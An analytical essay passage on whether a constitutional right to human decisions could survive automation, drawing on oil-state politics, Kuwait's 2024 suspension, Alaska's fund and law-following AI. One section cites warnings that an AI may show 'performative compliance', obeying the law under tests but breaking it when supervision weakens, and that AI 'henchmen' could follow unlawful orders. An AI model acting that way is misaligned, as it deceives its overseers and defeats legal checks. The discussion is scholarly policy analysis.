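
### Rivalry among the powerful

Groups other than the general public can also deter rulers from violating rights. Levinson points out that parties that expect to alternate in power may respect each other's rights, because each will need protection when it loses office. This reason for restraint doesn't depend on anyone's labour, so it would survive automation as long as control of the machines actually passed between the parties.

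In 1215, rebellious barons with their own soldiers forced King John of England to accept something close to the sample clause. In Magna Carta, he promised not to imprison any free man except "by the lawful judgment of his equals or by the law of the land". Within three months he had persuaded the pope to annul the charter, and the barons went to war. Later kings reissued it because they still needed the barons' support.

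The promise also shows that rivalry among the powerful may do little for everyone else. It covered free men, and a large part of England's population was unfree. If a few companies, generals and officials controlled the machines in a future state, they might insist on human judges for one another and leave everyone else to software. Rivals could also merge, or one could defeat the others. A ruler who breaks every promise will struggle to recruit allies, but this restrains him less if he needs fewer allies because machines do their work.

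### Whether machines would remove the need for people

The claim that automation will end a ruler's dependence on the public is a forecast and may be partly wrong. People may keep jobs that machines can't do or that customers prefer a person to do. Someone also has to maintain the machines, and those workers could become as important as soldiers once were. But if there are only a few thousand of them, the ruler can pay them well and watch them closely.

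AI could also help citizens resist. If it makes organising a strike or checking a government's claims easier, *q* may rise while *L* falls. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI representatives might argue for people's interests and keep up with events better than people can. Such help would be most useful while resistance could still hurt the ruler.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing work to machines doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights and the means to replace the systems. Each step from delegation to permanent loss therefore needs its own evidence. They are right to warn against treating the outcome as inevitable, but a decision right is effective only if someone can enforce it, and whether anyone could is the point in dispute. States that live on oil revenue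 provide some evidence, since their rulers already depend less on the public's taxes.

### A right that creates its own need for people

The sample clause has a weakness that most rights don't share. Rulers have usually needed people for work such as farming and fighting, and that need didn't depend on any law. A state with capable machines would need human decision-makers only because the clause required them, so a ruler who could set the clause aside would no longer need them.

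In the 1630s Charles I raised a tax called ship money without Parliament's consent, and his judges upheld it by seven votes to five. But he still needed local sheriffs to collect the tax and people to pay it, and by 1640 so many were refusing to pay that collection had largely collapsed. Short of money and fighting a war with the Scots, he had to summon Parliament.

Suppose 20,000 officials in a state decide on detentions and benefits, while machines do almost everything else. The officials threaten to walk out if the ruler cancels an election. The threat is serious as long as he obeys the sample clause, because he couldn't lawfully detain anyone without them. But he can remove the threat by letting machines make the decisions.

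The officials' refusal therefore can't be part of *L* when the ruler is deciding whether to break the clause itself. It can deter him from other acts, such as cancelling the election, but only if something besides the officials stops him from breaking the clause first. Entrenching the right more firmly doesn't solve this problem, because it arises when he stops obeying the law.

### When the clause could delay or expose a seizure of power

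The circle is complete only once the ruler can replace the officials immediately. If he has no software that can do their work, he needs them regardless of the law, and building a replacement takes time. Arms-control negotiators call a similar interval "breakout time", the time a country would need to produce enough material for one nuclear bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to lengthen it from two or three months to about a year, so that other states could react.

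The sample clause provides little breakout time because it allows software to advise the official. A state could obey the clause for decades while running a system that recommends a result in every case. The state could then break it just by treating the recommendations as final. Nebraska's case-mix index already places people in tiers, so removing the officials would take hardly any technical work.

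Drafters who wanted a longer delay could ban machine recommendations for imprisonment and require the relevant records to be kept in separate databases. Courts would lose any accuracy the software might have added. A determined government could still prepare a system in secret, but it would have to build and test it, and some of the people involved might disclose it.

The order in which a state automates also matters. If a ruler replaces the judges while the police and prison guards are still human, he depends on thousands of people to accept orders that no human judge has made. If he has already replaced the police and guards, the judges are the only people he still needs, and he needs them only because the clause requires human decisions. A right to a human decision would therefore protect people better if the law also kept humans in the security forces.

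The clause could make a seizure of power more visible. A decree ending human sentencing would give people a particular day on which to object, which gradual automation does not. If the state also had to publish the name of the official behind each order, a ruler who wanted to hide the change would have to invent thousands of officials or persuade real ones to lie.

Exposing an attempt to remove the right helps only if people can still do something about it. A decree ending sentencing by human judges might bring millions of workers out on strike in a country that depended on their labor, but if machines had replaced them, they might fill the streets without affecting the economy or the police.

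The clause may be more useful against the slow process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A ministry that automates decisions to save money isn't planning to defy the constitution, so it will normally obey a court order to stop. The country would keep many people who know how to judge a case and are used to saying no. But its government would still face growing pressure to remove them as machines improved and rival states saved money by automating.

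Entrenchment may therefore be most valuable in the years before machines can replace workers and soldiers. In the invented example above, raising the chance of resistance from 0.6 to 0.8 made the clause last three years longer. Those years would matter if people used them to create another check on the ruler while they could still insist on one.

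## Constitutional rights in states that live on oil revenue

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work, so the record of constitutional rights in such states is the closest available evidence on the sceptical argument.

Kuwait's rulers once depended on taxpayers. Around 1909, several of the country's richest pearl merchants sailed to Bahrain to protest new taxes. The ruler, Mubarak Al-Sabah, relied largely on merchants for his income, and he gave in to get them back, as Jill Crystal recounts in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990). Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946. In recent years its government has drawn more than four-fifths of its revenue from oil and charged no personal income tax, so merchants who left today would have much less effect.

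The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the idea of the rentier state its modern form in a 1970 study of Iran. He applied it to countries that regularly receive large payments from abroad, such as fees from oil companies for the right to extract oil. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987), pointing out that only a few people produce this income, while the government receives most of it and decides who else gets a share.

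Political scientists have proposed several ways that oil revenue weakens democracy. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends its money. The government can buy loyalty with jobs, housing and contracts, which leaves fewer people willing to fund or lead an opposition. It can also pay for a large security force without asking a parliament for the money, and that force makes opposition less likely to succeed.

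### Why writers on AI borrow the theory

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this theory to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They compare advanced AI to oil because it needs huge investment, will probably have few owners, and could produce income without most people's work. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to lose its reason to pay for schools, and they think this would happen even if parents still wanted human teachers.

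Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. But the share alone predicts little. By their own figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo, one of the world's poorest countries.

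Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use the same comparison to argue for a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes.) They want governments to adopt it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax wouldn't restore that incentive, because a government living on it would no longer depend on its citizens' work. The government would still depend on their spending, because the tax would apply only to AI services sold to final customers.

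The paper also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". That has been close to the truth for Venezuela since its economy collapsed in the 2010s, but is wrong for the other two. Saudi Arabia is a high-income country that gives its citizens free schooling and health care. In 2012 the Washington Post reported private estimates that 2 to 4 million Saudis, at most about a fifth of citizens, lived on less than about $530 a month.

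*The Intelligence Curse* itself quotes contrary evidence on Oman from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in oil states to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in Dhofar province when he began to expand public services, and he promised 50,000 new jobs when protests broke out in 2011. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove this threat, and that a ruler who has bought off his people can always return to repression. Still, Oman's services kept improving for more than thirty years after the rebellion ended.

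Citizens of the richer Gulf states are mostly comfortable but have few ways to make a ruler obey a constitution. People with a right to a human decision could end up in the same position, keeping their income but losing the means to enforce the right.

### The dispute over whether oil harms democracy

The American political scientist Michael Ross tested the theory statistically in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, including outside the Middle East, even after he allowed for income and other factors. He also found some evidence for the effects of low taxes, patronage and security spending.

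Ross's book *The Oil Curse* (2012) covers 170 countries from 1960 onwards. Democracy spread through much of the developing world after 1980 but hardly at all among oil producers, which were about 50 per cent more likely than other states to be autocracies.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, because oil states may differ from others for reasons that predate the oil. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors found oil there in 1938. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Their data covered 168 countries and went back as far as 1800. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on natural resources, and some of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

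Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed this data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They argue that combining two centuries of it hides a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Once governments nationalised the industry, they received the money themselves, and oil began to make a transition to democracy less likely.

This explanation fits the theory well, since a ruler can't live on money that a foreign company keeps. But after the 1970s, communism also collapsed and many Latin American dictatorships ended, for reasons unrelated to oil. Some oil states may have stayed autocratic because those reasons didn't apply to them.

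The finding also concerns autocracies that fail to become democracies. The statistics are weaker evidence about whether existing rights can survive, which is what supporters of the sample clause mostly need to know.

### Kuwait's constitution of 1962

Kuwait is a useful case because its people had an elected parliament and an entrenched constitution to lose. The constitution protected both, according to an unofficial translation on Refworld. Article 174 requires the Emir and two-thirds of the National Assembly to agree to any amendment. Article 175 bars any change to the principles of liberty and equality except to strengthen them. Under Article 181, nobody may suspend any provision except under martial law, and even then the Assembly must be free to meet. Martial law lapses unless a majority of the Assembly approves it.

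On 10 May 2024 Kuwait's emir, Mishal Al-Ahmad Al-Sabah, dissolved an Assembly that voters had elected five weeks earlier. His order, whose text Star Vision News published, also suspended all or part of seven articles of the constitution for up to four years.

| Suspended provision | What it required |
|---|---|
| Article 51 | The Emir and the Assembly share the power to make laws |
| Article 56, second and third paragraphs | Ministers come from the Assembly and elsewhere, and number no more than a third of its members |
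| Article 71, second paragraph | The Emir submits emergency decrees to the Assembly |
| Article 79 | No law takes effect without the Assembly's approval |
| Article 107 | An election follows within two months of a dissolution, or the old Assembly returns |
| Article 174 | Amendments need the Emir and two-thirds of the Assembly |
| Article 181 | No suspension of the constitution except under martial law |

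The Emir thus suspended the amendment rule and the ban on suspension together. The ban still applied when he issued the order, and he had not declared martial law, so nothing in the constitution authorised it. Verfassungsblog's *The Emir Giveth, the Emir Taketh Away* (2024) calls the decision "blatantly unconstitutional". Orbán and Bukele, by contrast, took care to follow their countries' amendment rules.

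As a safeguard, Article 107 automatically restored the dissolved Assembly's full powers if the government failed to hold an election in time, without the need for a court ruling. But even an automatic rule needs people to carry it out. Someone has to open the chamber, and officials have to treat the members' votes as law.

The order left the articles on individual rights in force, but the Emir and his ministers can now weaken them by decree. Article 38, for example, says that nobody may enter a home without permission except as the law specifies. Because the order lets the Emir and his ministers make laws by decree, they can write the exceptions themselves. They can also change the laws on the courts. In August 2026 the cabinet approved draft decrees on the judiciary, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Cabinet Approves Major Judicial, Economic Court and Nationality Law Reforms* (2026). If Kuwait's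 constitution had contained the sample clause, the Emir could have left it unchanged and issued a decree defining "considered the case".

### How Kuwaitis and their courts responded

Few people protested. Verfassungsblog attributes this partly to the Emir's background in the security services and to growing cynicism about democracy, but warns against mistaking silence for consent. Within days of the order, prosecutors detained former member of parliament Waleed al-Tabtabaie over a social-media post about the Emir's powers.

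The Emir's complaint about deadlock also had some basis. Noh (2024), in *Kuwait's Suspended Parliament*, counts ten dissolutions of the Assembly since 2006, along with three nullifications by the Constitutional Court. Elected members and ministers chosen by the Emir had blocked each other for years, delaying a new debt law and large building projects.

No court appears to have ruled on the order. The Constitutional Court, which had annulled elections, never ruled on the two earlier suspensions, in 1976 and 1986, either.

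The suspension still seemed to be in force at the end of 2026, with about a year and a half of the four years left. On 1 December the cabinet told the defence minister to draft a law creating a space agency. It also raised the threshold for oversight by the State Audit Bureau, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Cabinet reviews security threats, business reforms and major policy changes* (2026). The constitution attaches the bureau to the Assembly, so the ministers were loosening a check meant for parliament to have on them.

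Izzak's *Amir dissolves National Assembly, suspends constitution for 4 years* reported that Kuwait's Emir had ordered a committee to amend the constitution, but no new text appears to have been published. International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024) notes that the order left no clear way to restore the Assembly.

If elections return, fewer people may be able to vote in them. Since 2024 the government has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people. Some had used forged documents or held a second nationality, but many were women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. The Straits Times' *Kuwait strips naturalised citizens of voting rights* reports that a decree of August 2026 also took the vote from naturalised citizens, who could previously vote after 30 years.

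In a country where the state employs most working citizens and subsidises their housing, people who lose their citizenship can also lose their jobs and housing subsidies. In Kuwait, officials decided whose citizenship to revoke, so requiring a human decision would not have prevented the revocations. Kuwaiti law also keeps nationality cases out of the administrative courts.

### What ended the earlier suspensions

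Kuwait only partly fits rentier theory. Its people pay no income tax, yet they have demanded representation for decades. In April 2024, turnout was 62 per cent, and voters re-elected much the same opposition. Other Gulf monarchies have as much oil but no comparable parliament, so oil doesn't determine how much people want a parliament. In 2024 Kuwaitis had no way to penalise the Emir for ignoring them.

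Kuwait's Emir suspended the National Assembly in 1986, and a large pro-democracy movement failed to change his mind. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the ruling family, in exile in Saudi Arabia, needed the support of leading Kuwaitis and of the United States, and both wanted the Assembly back. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait* attributes the 1992 election to a meeting between the family and prominent Kuwaitis in Jeddah in October 1990 and to American pressure after the war.

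This supports the sceptic's claim that rulers respect a constitution when they need other people. But the constitution still helped the movement by giving it a definite demand, the return of a particular parliament with known powers.

The amendment rule also worked as intended. In 1982 the government proposed sixteen amendments, including one that would have let martial law last longer, but dropped them the next year after months of debate. Nobody has ever amended Kuwait's constitution, but its rulers have suspended parts of it three times. Counting amendments, as the statistical studies of constitutional rigidity do, would miss those suspensions and make the constitution look exceptionally well protected.

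### Qatar's referendum

Qatar abolished its legislative elections lawfully. The constitution its voters approved in 2003 provided for citizens to elect 30 of the 45 members of the Shura Council, a legislature with limited powers. They first did so in October 2021. Three years later Emir Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani proposed to appoint all the members himself, arguing that the campaign had set families and tribes against one another.

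The council approved the change unanimously, and voters approved it on 5 November 2024. Officially, 90.6 per cent were in favour on a turnout of 84 per cent. Many Qataris may sincerely have preferred the change. But Qatar bans political parties, so no party could campaign against it, and the elections had not existed long enough for many people to build careers around them. A referendum requirement would protect the sample clause much better in a country where opponents of repeal can organise.

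### Norway, Botswana and institutions older than the revenue

Norway is the usual example of a country where constitutional rights survived oil wealth. When drillers made the first big discovery in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an active press. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that fairly strong democracies did not.

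Botswana had much less time, because prospectors found its first large diamond deposit in 1967, a year after independence. However, the new state could build on an older tradition of public assemblies at which chiefs had to listen to their people. Botswana has held competitive elections since independence. In 2024, after diamond sales slumped, the party that had governed for 58 years lost the election and gave up power within days.

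Courts have also ruled against Botswana's government on behalf of people with little power. In 2006 the High Court found that the government had wrongly removed San people from their land in the Central Kalahari Game Reserve. The government complied as narrowly as it could, allowing only those named in the case to return freely and refusing to let them use a well. Another judgment, in 2011, established their right to water.

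Political institutions that predate oil revenue don't always survive it. Iran, the subject of Mahdavy's study, adopted a constitution with an elected parliament in 1906, two years before prospectors struck oil. The Shah still ruled as an autocrat after a coup in 1953, while his oil revenue grew. The United States and Britain helped organise the coup, so oil money was not the only cause. Kuwait had an elected council in 1938, before it exported any oil, and the ruler closed it within months. Predating oil seems to help institutions only where they already have enough support to restrain a ruler.

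Norway and Botswana are also imperfect tests because neither government stopped needing taxpayers. Diamonds have at times supplied about half of Botswana's public revenue. Oil supplies less than a third of Norway's, although Drago and Laine list Norway among the rentier states. Timor-Leste comes closer to a full test because petroleum began to pay for most of its budget soon after it adopted a democratic constitution in 2002. It had a violent crisis in 2006, but since then parties have repeatedly handed over power after losing elections. So a democracy can last at least two decades without relying mainly on its people's taxes, although Timor-Leste's rulers still needed soldiers and officials.

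### Differences between oil income and AI income

Some differences suggest that AI would leave people weaker than oil has. A ruler who lives on oil revenue needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire, but machines could replace them. He also needs foreign buyers and often foreign protectors, as Kuwait's ruling family did in 1990. His income falls when the oil price does, and the oil will eventually run out, which gives him a reason to develop other industries and the skills they require. Income from AI need not run out, so a ruler who lives on it may have less reason to do so.

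Oil states also need workers, but many of those workers gain little power from being needed. Foreigners make up about two-thirds of Kuwait's population and do most of the work in private companies. They can't vote, and the government can deport them and recruit others. The Gulf shows that a ruler can depend on workers without granting them rights, as long as he can easily replace each of them. AI would put citizens in a similar position by making them replaceable too.

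Other differences favour the population. In most oil states the government owns the oil, while AI income may go to many companies and their shareholders. A government would have to tax these owners, who could bargain with it or move elsewhere, much as Kuwait's pearl merchants did. In this respect AI resembles oil before the nationalisations of the 1970s, a period in which Haber and Menaldo's data show no clear harm to democracy from oil. The owners might bargain only for themselves, but wider ownership would give more people something to bargain with. Alaska's oil fund pays residents a yearly dividend but leaves the state in control of the income.

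AI companies may also need domestic customers, whereas the ruler of an oil state can sell nearly all its oil abroad. Many of the countries likely to earn the most from AI are established democracies. Norway was also one when it found oil, unlike most Gulf states.

The analogy supports a fairly narrow claim, that a ruler with his own income can set aside a well-entrenched constitution and lose little by it, at least for several years. Kuwait's Emir did so while the text stayed unamended. Depending less on taxpayers reduces what such a ruler stands to lose, the *L* in the earlier model, but the oil states differ too much to show how far *L* must fall before a right fails. No oil state has yet replaced its soldiers, officials and workers as well as its taxpayers, so the oil evidence can't settle what would happen to a right to a human decision in an established democracy that had replaced all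 four groups.

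## What could enforce the right without dependence on the public

Kuwait's Emir could suspend parts of the constitution because nobody he depended on punished him for it. The sceptical argument rests on the premise that every ruler will be in that position once machines replace workers and soldiers. The argument would fail if someone other than the public could punish a ruler heavily for violating the right.

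### Rival parties and rival owners

Parties that expect to alternate in power have a selfish reason to protect independent courts and each other's rights. Tom Ginsburg calls this the insurance theory in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). When South Korea's politicians wrote a new constitution in 1987, none of the main factions could be sure of winning, and they created a powerful constitutional court. Taiwan's dominant party had less need for a powerful court, and judges there were more cautious until the party's hold on power weakened.

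Suppose independent courts harm a party by 10 units in each term it governs and benefit it by 30 units in each term it spends in opposition. The party gains from having them if its chance of losing the next election is above one in four. If that chance is only 5 per cent, it expects a benefit of 1.5 units and a harm of 9.5, so it would rather control the judges.

Mexico has gone through both situations. The PRI had governed since 1929. In December 1994, President Ernesto Zedillo's PRI government replaced a weak Supreme Court of 26 justices with one of 11, and let eight of them annul a law for everyone. Jodi Finkel's *Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy* (2005) explains the reform as preparation for losing power, and the PRI did lose the presidency in 2000. But the protection lasted only while later governments also expected to lose power. Once Morena dominated Congress, it replaced the court,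 and the new justices dismissed the PRI's challenge to an amendment.

A group whose machines did the policing and fighting could be more confident of staying in power than Morena, because its rivals might have no way to remove it even by force. Competing owners of AI companies would still need courts to settle their disputes and to stop the ruler from seizing their property. But owners don't take turns in government or expect to be arrested, so they might be content with courts that protect only business. Dubai's financial centre has its own English-language courts for commercial disputes, whose judges include foreigners, while the emirate's ordinary courts try criminal cases.

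Egypt did better for a while. Tamir Moustafa argues in *The Struggle for Constitutional Power* (2007) that President Anwar Sadat set up the Supreme Constitutional Court in 1979 largely to reassure investors who feared nationalisation. The court later struck down two election laws, and both times the government had to dissolve parliament. In 2001 President Hosni Mubarak appointed a chief justice from outside the court, who brought in new judges, and the court challenged the government much less afterwards.

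Drafters of the sample clause could make owners more useful in enforcing the right by requiring the same judges to hear business disputes and detention cases. A ruler who packed the court to get his detentions approved would then damage a court that investors relied on. The constitution would also have to forbid special courts, because otherwise the ruler could create a separate court for investors.

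### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If machines make arrests, they might refuse to make unlawful ones. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, should obey a broad set of laws when they work in high-stakes settings such as government, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would be loyal to the people it works for, but only within the law. Otherwise, the paper warns, a government could staff itself with "AI henchmen" that follow unlawful orders more readily than human employees do. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that a state should verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it any government power.

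Suppose a minister tells the software that runs a prison to hold a protester. Before locking the cell, the software checks that there is a detention order, that a named official with the right authority made it, and that she opened the file before deciding. If any of this is missing, the software leaves the door open. It only has to decline, not report the minister or resist him. Police officers who insist on seeing a warrant provide the same check today.

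The clause has a circular weakness, because a ruler needs human deciders only under a rule he can ignore. Machines that obeyed the rule would help, since a ruler who ignored it still couldn't get them to lock anyone up.

Law-following systems would also make the details of entrenchment matter more. In Kuwait, such a system should have refused to enforce the decrees that followed the Emir's unlawful suspension order. But it would have obeyed Orbán and Bukele, because their parties used the amendment rules. It would presumably also accept a captured court's ruling that an official who spent ten seconds on a case had "considered" it. Designers could train it to reject such rulings, but then the software, or whoever trained it, would be deciding what the constitution means.

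A law-following machine would also carry out cruel but lawful orders. The English jurors who valued stolen goods at 39 shillings did so to avoid a punishment the law required. Software built to follow the law would have recorded the true value.

Some laws are hard for software to apply. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many rules depend on human concepts such as intent, and that an action can be harmless when a person does it but harmful at a machine's speed and scale. Software would have similar trouble with the sample clause, since it can't tell whether an official who opened a file thought about the case.

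The most obvious objection is that whoever trains the system can train the refusal out of it. Training may also fail without sabotage. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) warns of "performative compliance", in which a system obeys the law during tests and breaks it when supervision weakens.

Drafters could divide control over changes to the software. The prison's computers might accept an update only if the ministry, the highest court and a parliamentary committee had each signed it with its own digital key. A ruler could threaten the people who held the keys, or replace the computers. But replacing the computers would take time and skilled staff, which would lengthen the breakout time.

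### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for limiting what its Claude AI models could do. The company had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but would not let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). When talks failed in late February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally associated with foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut their ties with it. Within hours its main rival, OpenAI, had made its own deal with the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

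The Pentagon argued that a private supplier shouldn't decide how the military operates. This concern is reasonable because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he considered the two exceptions to be about broad areas of use and thought current AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

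Two courts reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but said that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*).

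On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers the risk that a supplier may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had done so by training restrictions into Claude, and that its motives didn't matter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges also cited Claude's past refusals of government tasks, which Anthropic had later resolved. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't ban Claude from the whole federal government.

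In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, before the court had decided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request.

Anthropic's limits covered uses that the government considered lawful, whereas a law-following system would refuse only unlawful ones. But if the September ruling stands, a government could argue that a supplier also "manipulates" a model by training it to refuse detentions that no human has decided. It could then exclude that supplier and buy from one whose model would comply. Competition between AI companies makes this easier. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did several technology trade associations, according to the docket in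 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but the Pentagon still had other suppliers.

A legislature could block this route by requiring the refusal in every system the state buys. That would also answer the Pentagon's objection, because elected representatives would set the limit. Drafters would have to entrench the requirement along with the sample clause, or an ordinary majority could repeal it later.

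### Alaska's fund and Alaskans' dividend

People who can no longer withhold their work might keep some influence if they owned part of the machines. Alaska has given its residents a share of its oil wealth for more than forty years, and its experience shows that much depends on exactly what the constitution protects.

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. The state may use the fund's principal only for investments that produce income, and would need another constitutional amendment to spend it. The income goes to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". A later statute created a yearly dividend. Under its formula, eligible residents share half of 21 per cent of the fund's net income over the last five years, which is slightly more than half of an average year's income.

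In 2016, when low oil prices had left Alaska with a large deficit, the legislature approved the usual transfer for residents' dividends, an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker cut it to $695.65 million. Overriding him required three-quarters of the legislators, who met in July but didn't vote on an override. Each resident received $1,022, about half of what they had expected. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker said the cut was necessary to keep dividends going in future.

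State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" allowed the dividend statute to transfer the money automatically, with no yearly vote or veto. The state's supreme court ruled against them in August 2017. Winfree (2017), writing for the court in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, explained that the 1976 amendment had reserved money going into the fund but not the income coming out of it, so the dividend had to go through the ordinary budget every year.

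The principal has stayed protected, but politicians now negotiate the dividend every year. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore full payments, but the legislature kept setting lower ones. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same amount as the first one in 1982, but after inflation it was worth less than a third as much.

Alaska's constitution stops politicians from spending the state's Permanent Fund, but it doesn't entitle residents to payments from it. A country that wanted its people to live on a share of AI profits would need to entrench both the fund and the payments, making the payments a debt that the treasury must pay each person without a yearly vote.

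Even a guaranteed payment would give people income but no control. Alaskans can't vote the Alaska Permanent Fund's shares or withdraw their portion of the capital, so they have nothing to withhold from a governor except their votes. Voting shares in AI companies would give people more leverage, because they could instruct a company to stop serving a government that locked people up without human decisions. But share ownership is also only a legal right, and a ruler who already controlled the machines could ignore it. Ownership could restrain him only if the company's engineers, or the machines themselves, still followed instructions from its lawful owners.

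### Sanctions and conditions on trade

Foreign governments don't depend on a ruler's machines for their own survival, so they can sometimes punish him when nobody at home can. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, examined 204 cases and judged sanctions at least partly successful in 34 per cent. They succeeded about half the time when the aim was a modest change of policy, but less than a third of the time when it was regime change. Robert Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition of Hufbauer's book and accepted only five, partly because military force better explained many of the others.

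Bringing back human judges would be a modest change for a government that had replaced them with machines to save money. A ruler who relied on the machines to jail his opponents would resist the change, because he could lose power.

Sanctions often rely on the public too. They cause shortages and job losses, which the sanctioning governments hope will lead citizens to pressure their rulers. That wouldn't work on a ruler who had nothing to fear from his citizens, though they would still suffer the shortages. Sanctions would have to target something he needed himself. The most advanced chips are a good candidate, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print them. A few governments acting together could stop a ruler from replacing or expanding his computers, although those he already had would keep running for years.

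This kind of pressure works best against countries that import their technology. The states with the most capable AI are the hardest to sanction, and they can retaliate. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that wouldn't withdraw their taxes on digital services. They suggest that a regional coalition could resist such threats better than a single country could.

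Money from abroad bought a real reform in Hungary. The EU withheld billions of euros partly because of concerns about the independence of Hungarian courts, and in May 2023 Hungary's parliament strengthened the council that represents judges. That December the European Commission gave Hungary access to about €10.2 billion, saying the country had met the conditions on the courts. But the decision came a day before a summit at which EU leaders needed Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, not to block membership talks with Ukraine, and the European Parliament later sued the Commission for releasing the money.

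An outside enforcer usually wants several things from a government, so a ruler can offer one of them in exchange for being left alone about the rest. A treaty could reduce this risk by making the penalty automatic once an independent court finds a violation, and by requiring a public vote of the other members to lift it early.

### Acting while the public still has leverage

All these enforcers are easier to set up before the public loses its leverage. A parliament that still depends on voters can entrench a dividend or require law-following software, while a ruler who doesn't need the public has no reason to grant either. Supporters of early adoption conclude that protections should be in place before automation.

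In an earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 3*, O'Keefe raised the problem of making early promises hold later. Countries or companies might make commitments now about what they will do once they have AI as capable as people, but these commitments are less credible if their AI agents will break the law for them. The timing argument therefore depends on whether early adoption creates anything that a later ruler would find hard to undo.

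Independent offices could enforce the right without depending on the public. More than 10,000 local authorities run elections in the United States, alongside state officials whom the president can't dismiss. In January 2021 President Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than Trump's losing margin in the state. Raffensperger refused, and he kept his job because Georgia's voters had elected him. A country could spread decisions about detention and benefits across many bodies in the same way, each with its own method of appointment, so that a ruler couldn't take control of them all without being noticed. A ruler could still weaken them one by one. Georgia's legislature, for example, removed Raffensperger as chair of the state election board two months after his refusal became public.

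Habits could help enforce the right, though they take a long time to build. After thirty years in which every prison sentence carried a judge's name, an unsigned one would look wrong to guards, lawyers and journalists, even if they had never read the constitution. But the habit would last only as long as people still did those jobs.

A country could keep a register abroad of who decided each detention. Estonia already stores copies of important state databases in Luxembourg so that it could restore them after an attack. The register would make it much harder for a later government to fabricate who made a decision or delete the record of a detainee. It would also help foreign governments prove a violation. If the regime fell, the register could help a court try those responsible, though that prospect wouldn't stop a ruler who was confident of staying in power.

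Adopting the right early can't make a future ruler need the population. An office can refuse an order, but if machines can carry it out anyway, the refusal only creates a record of the order.

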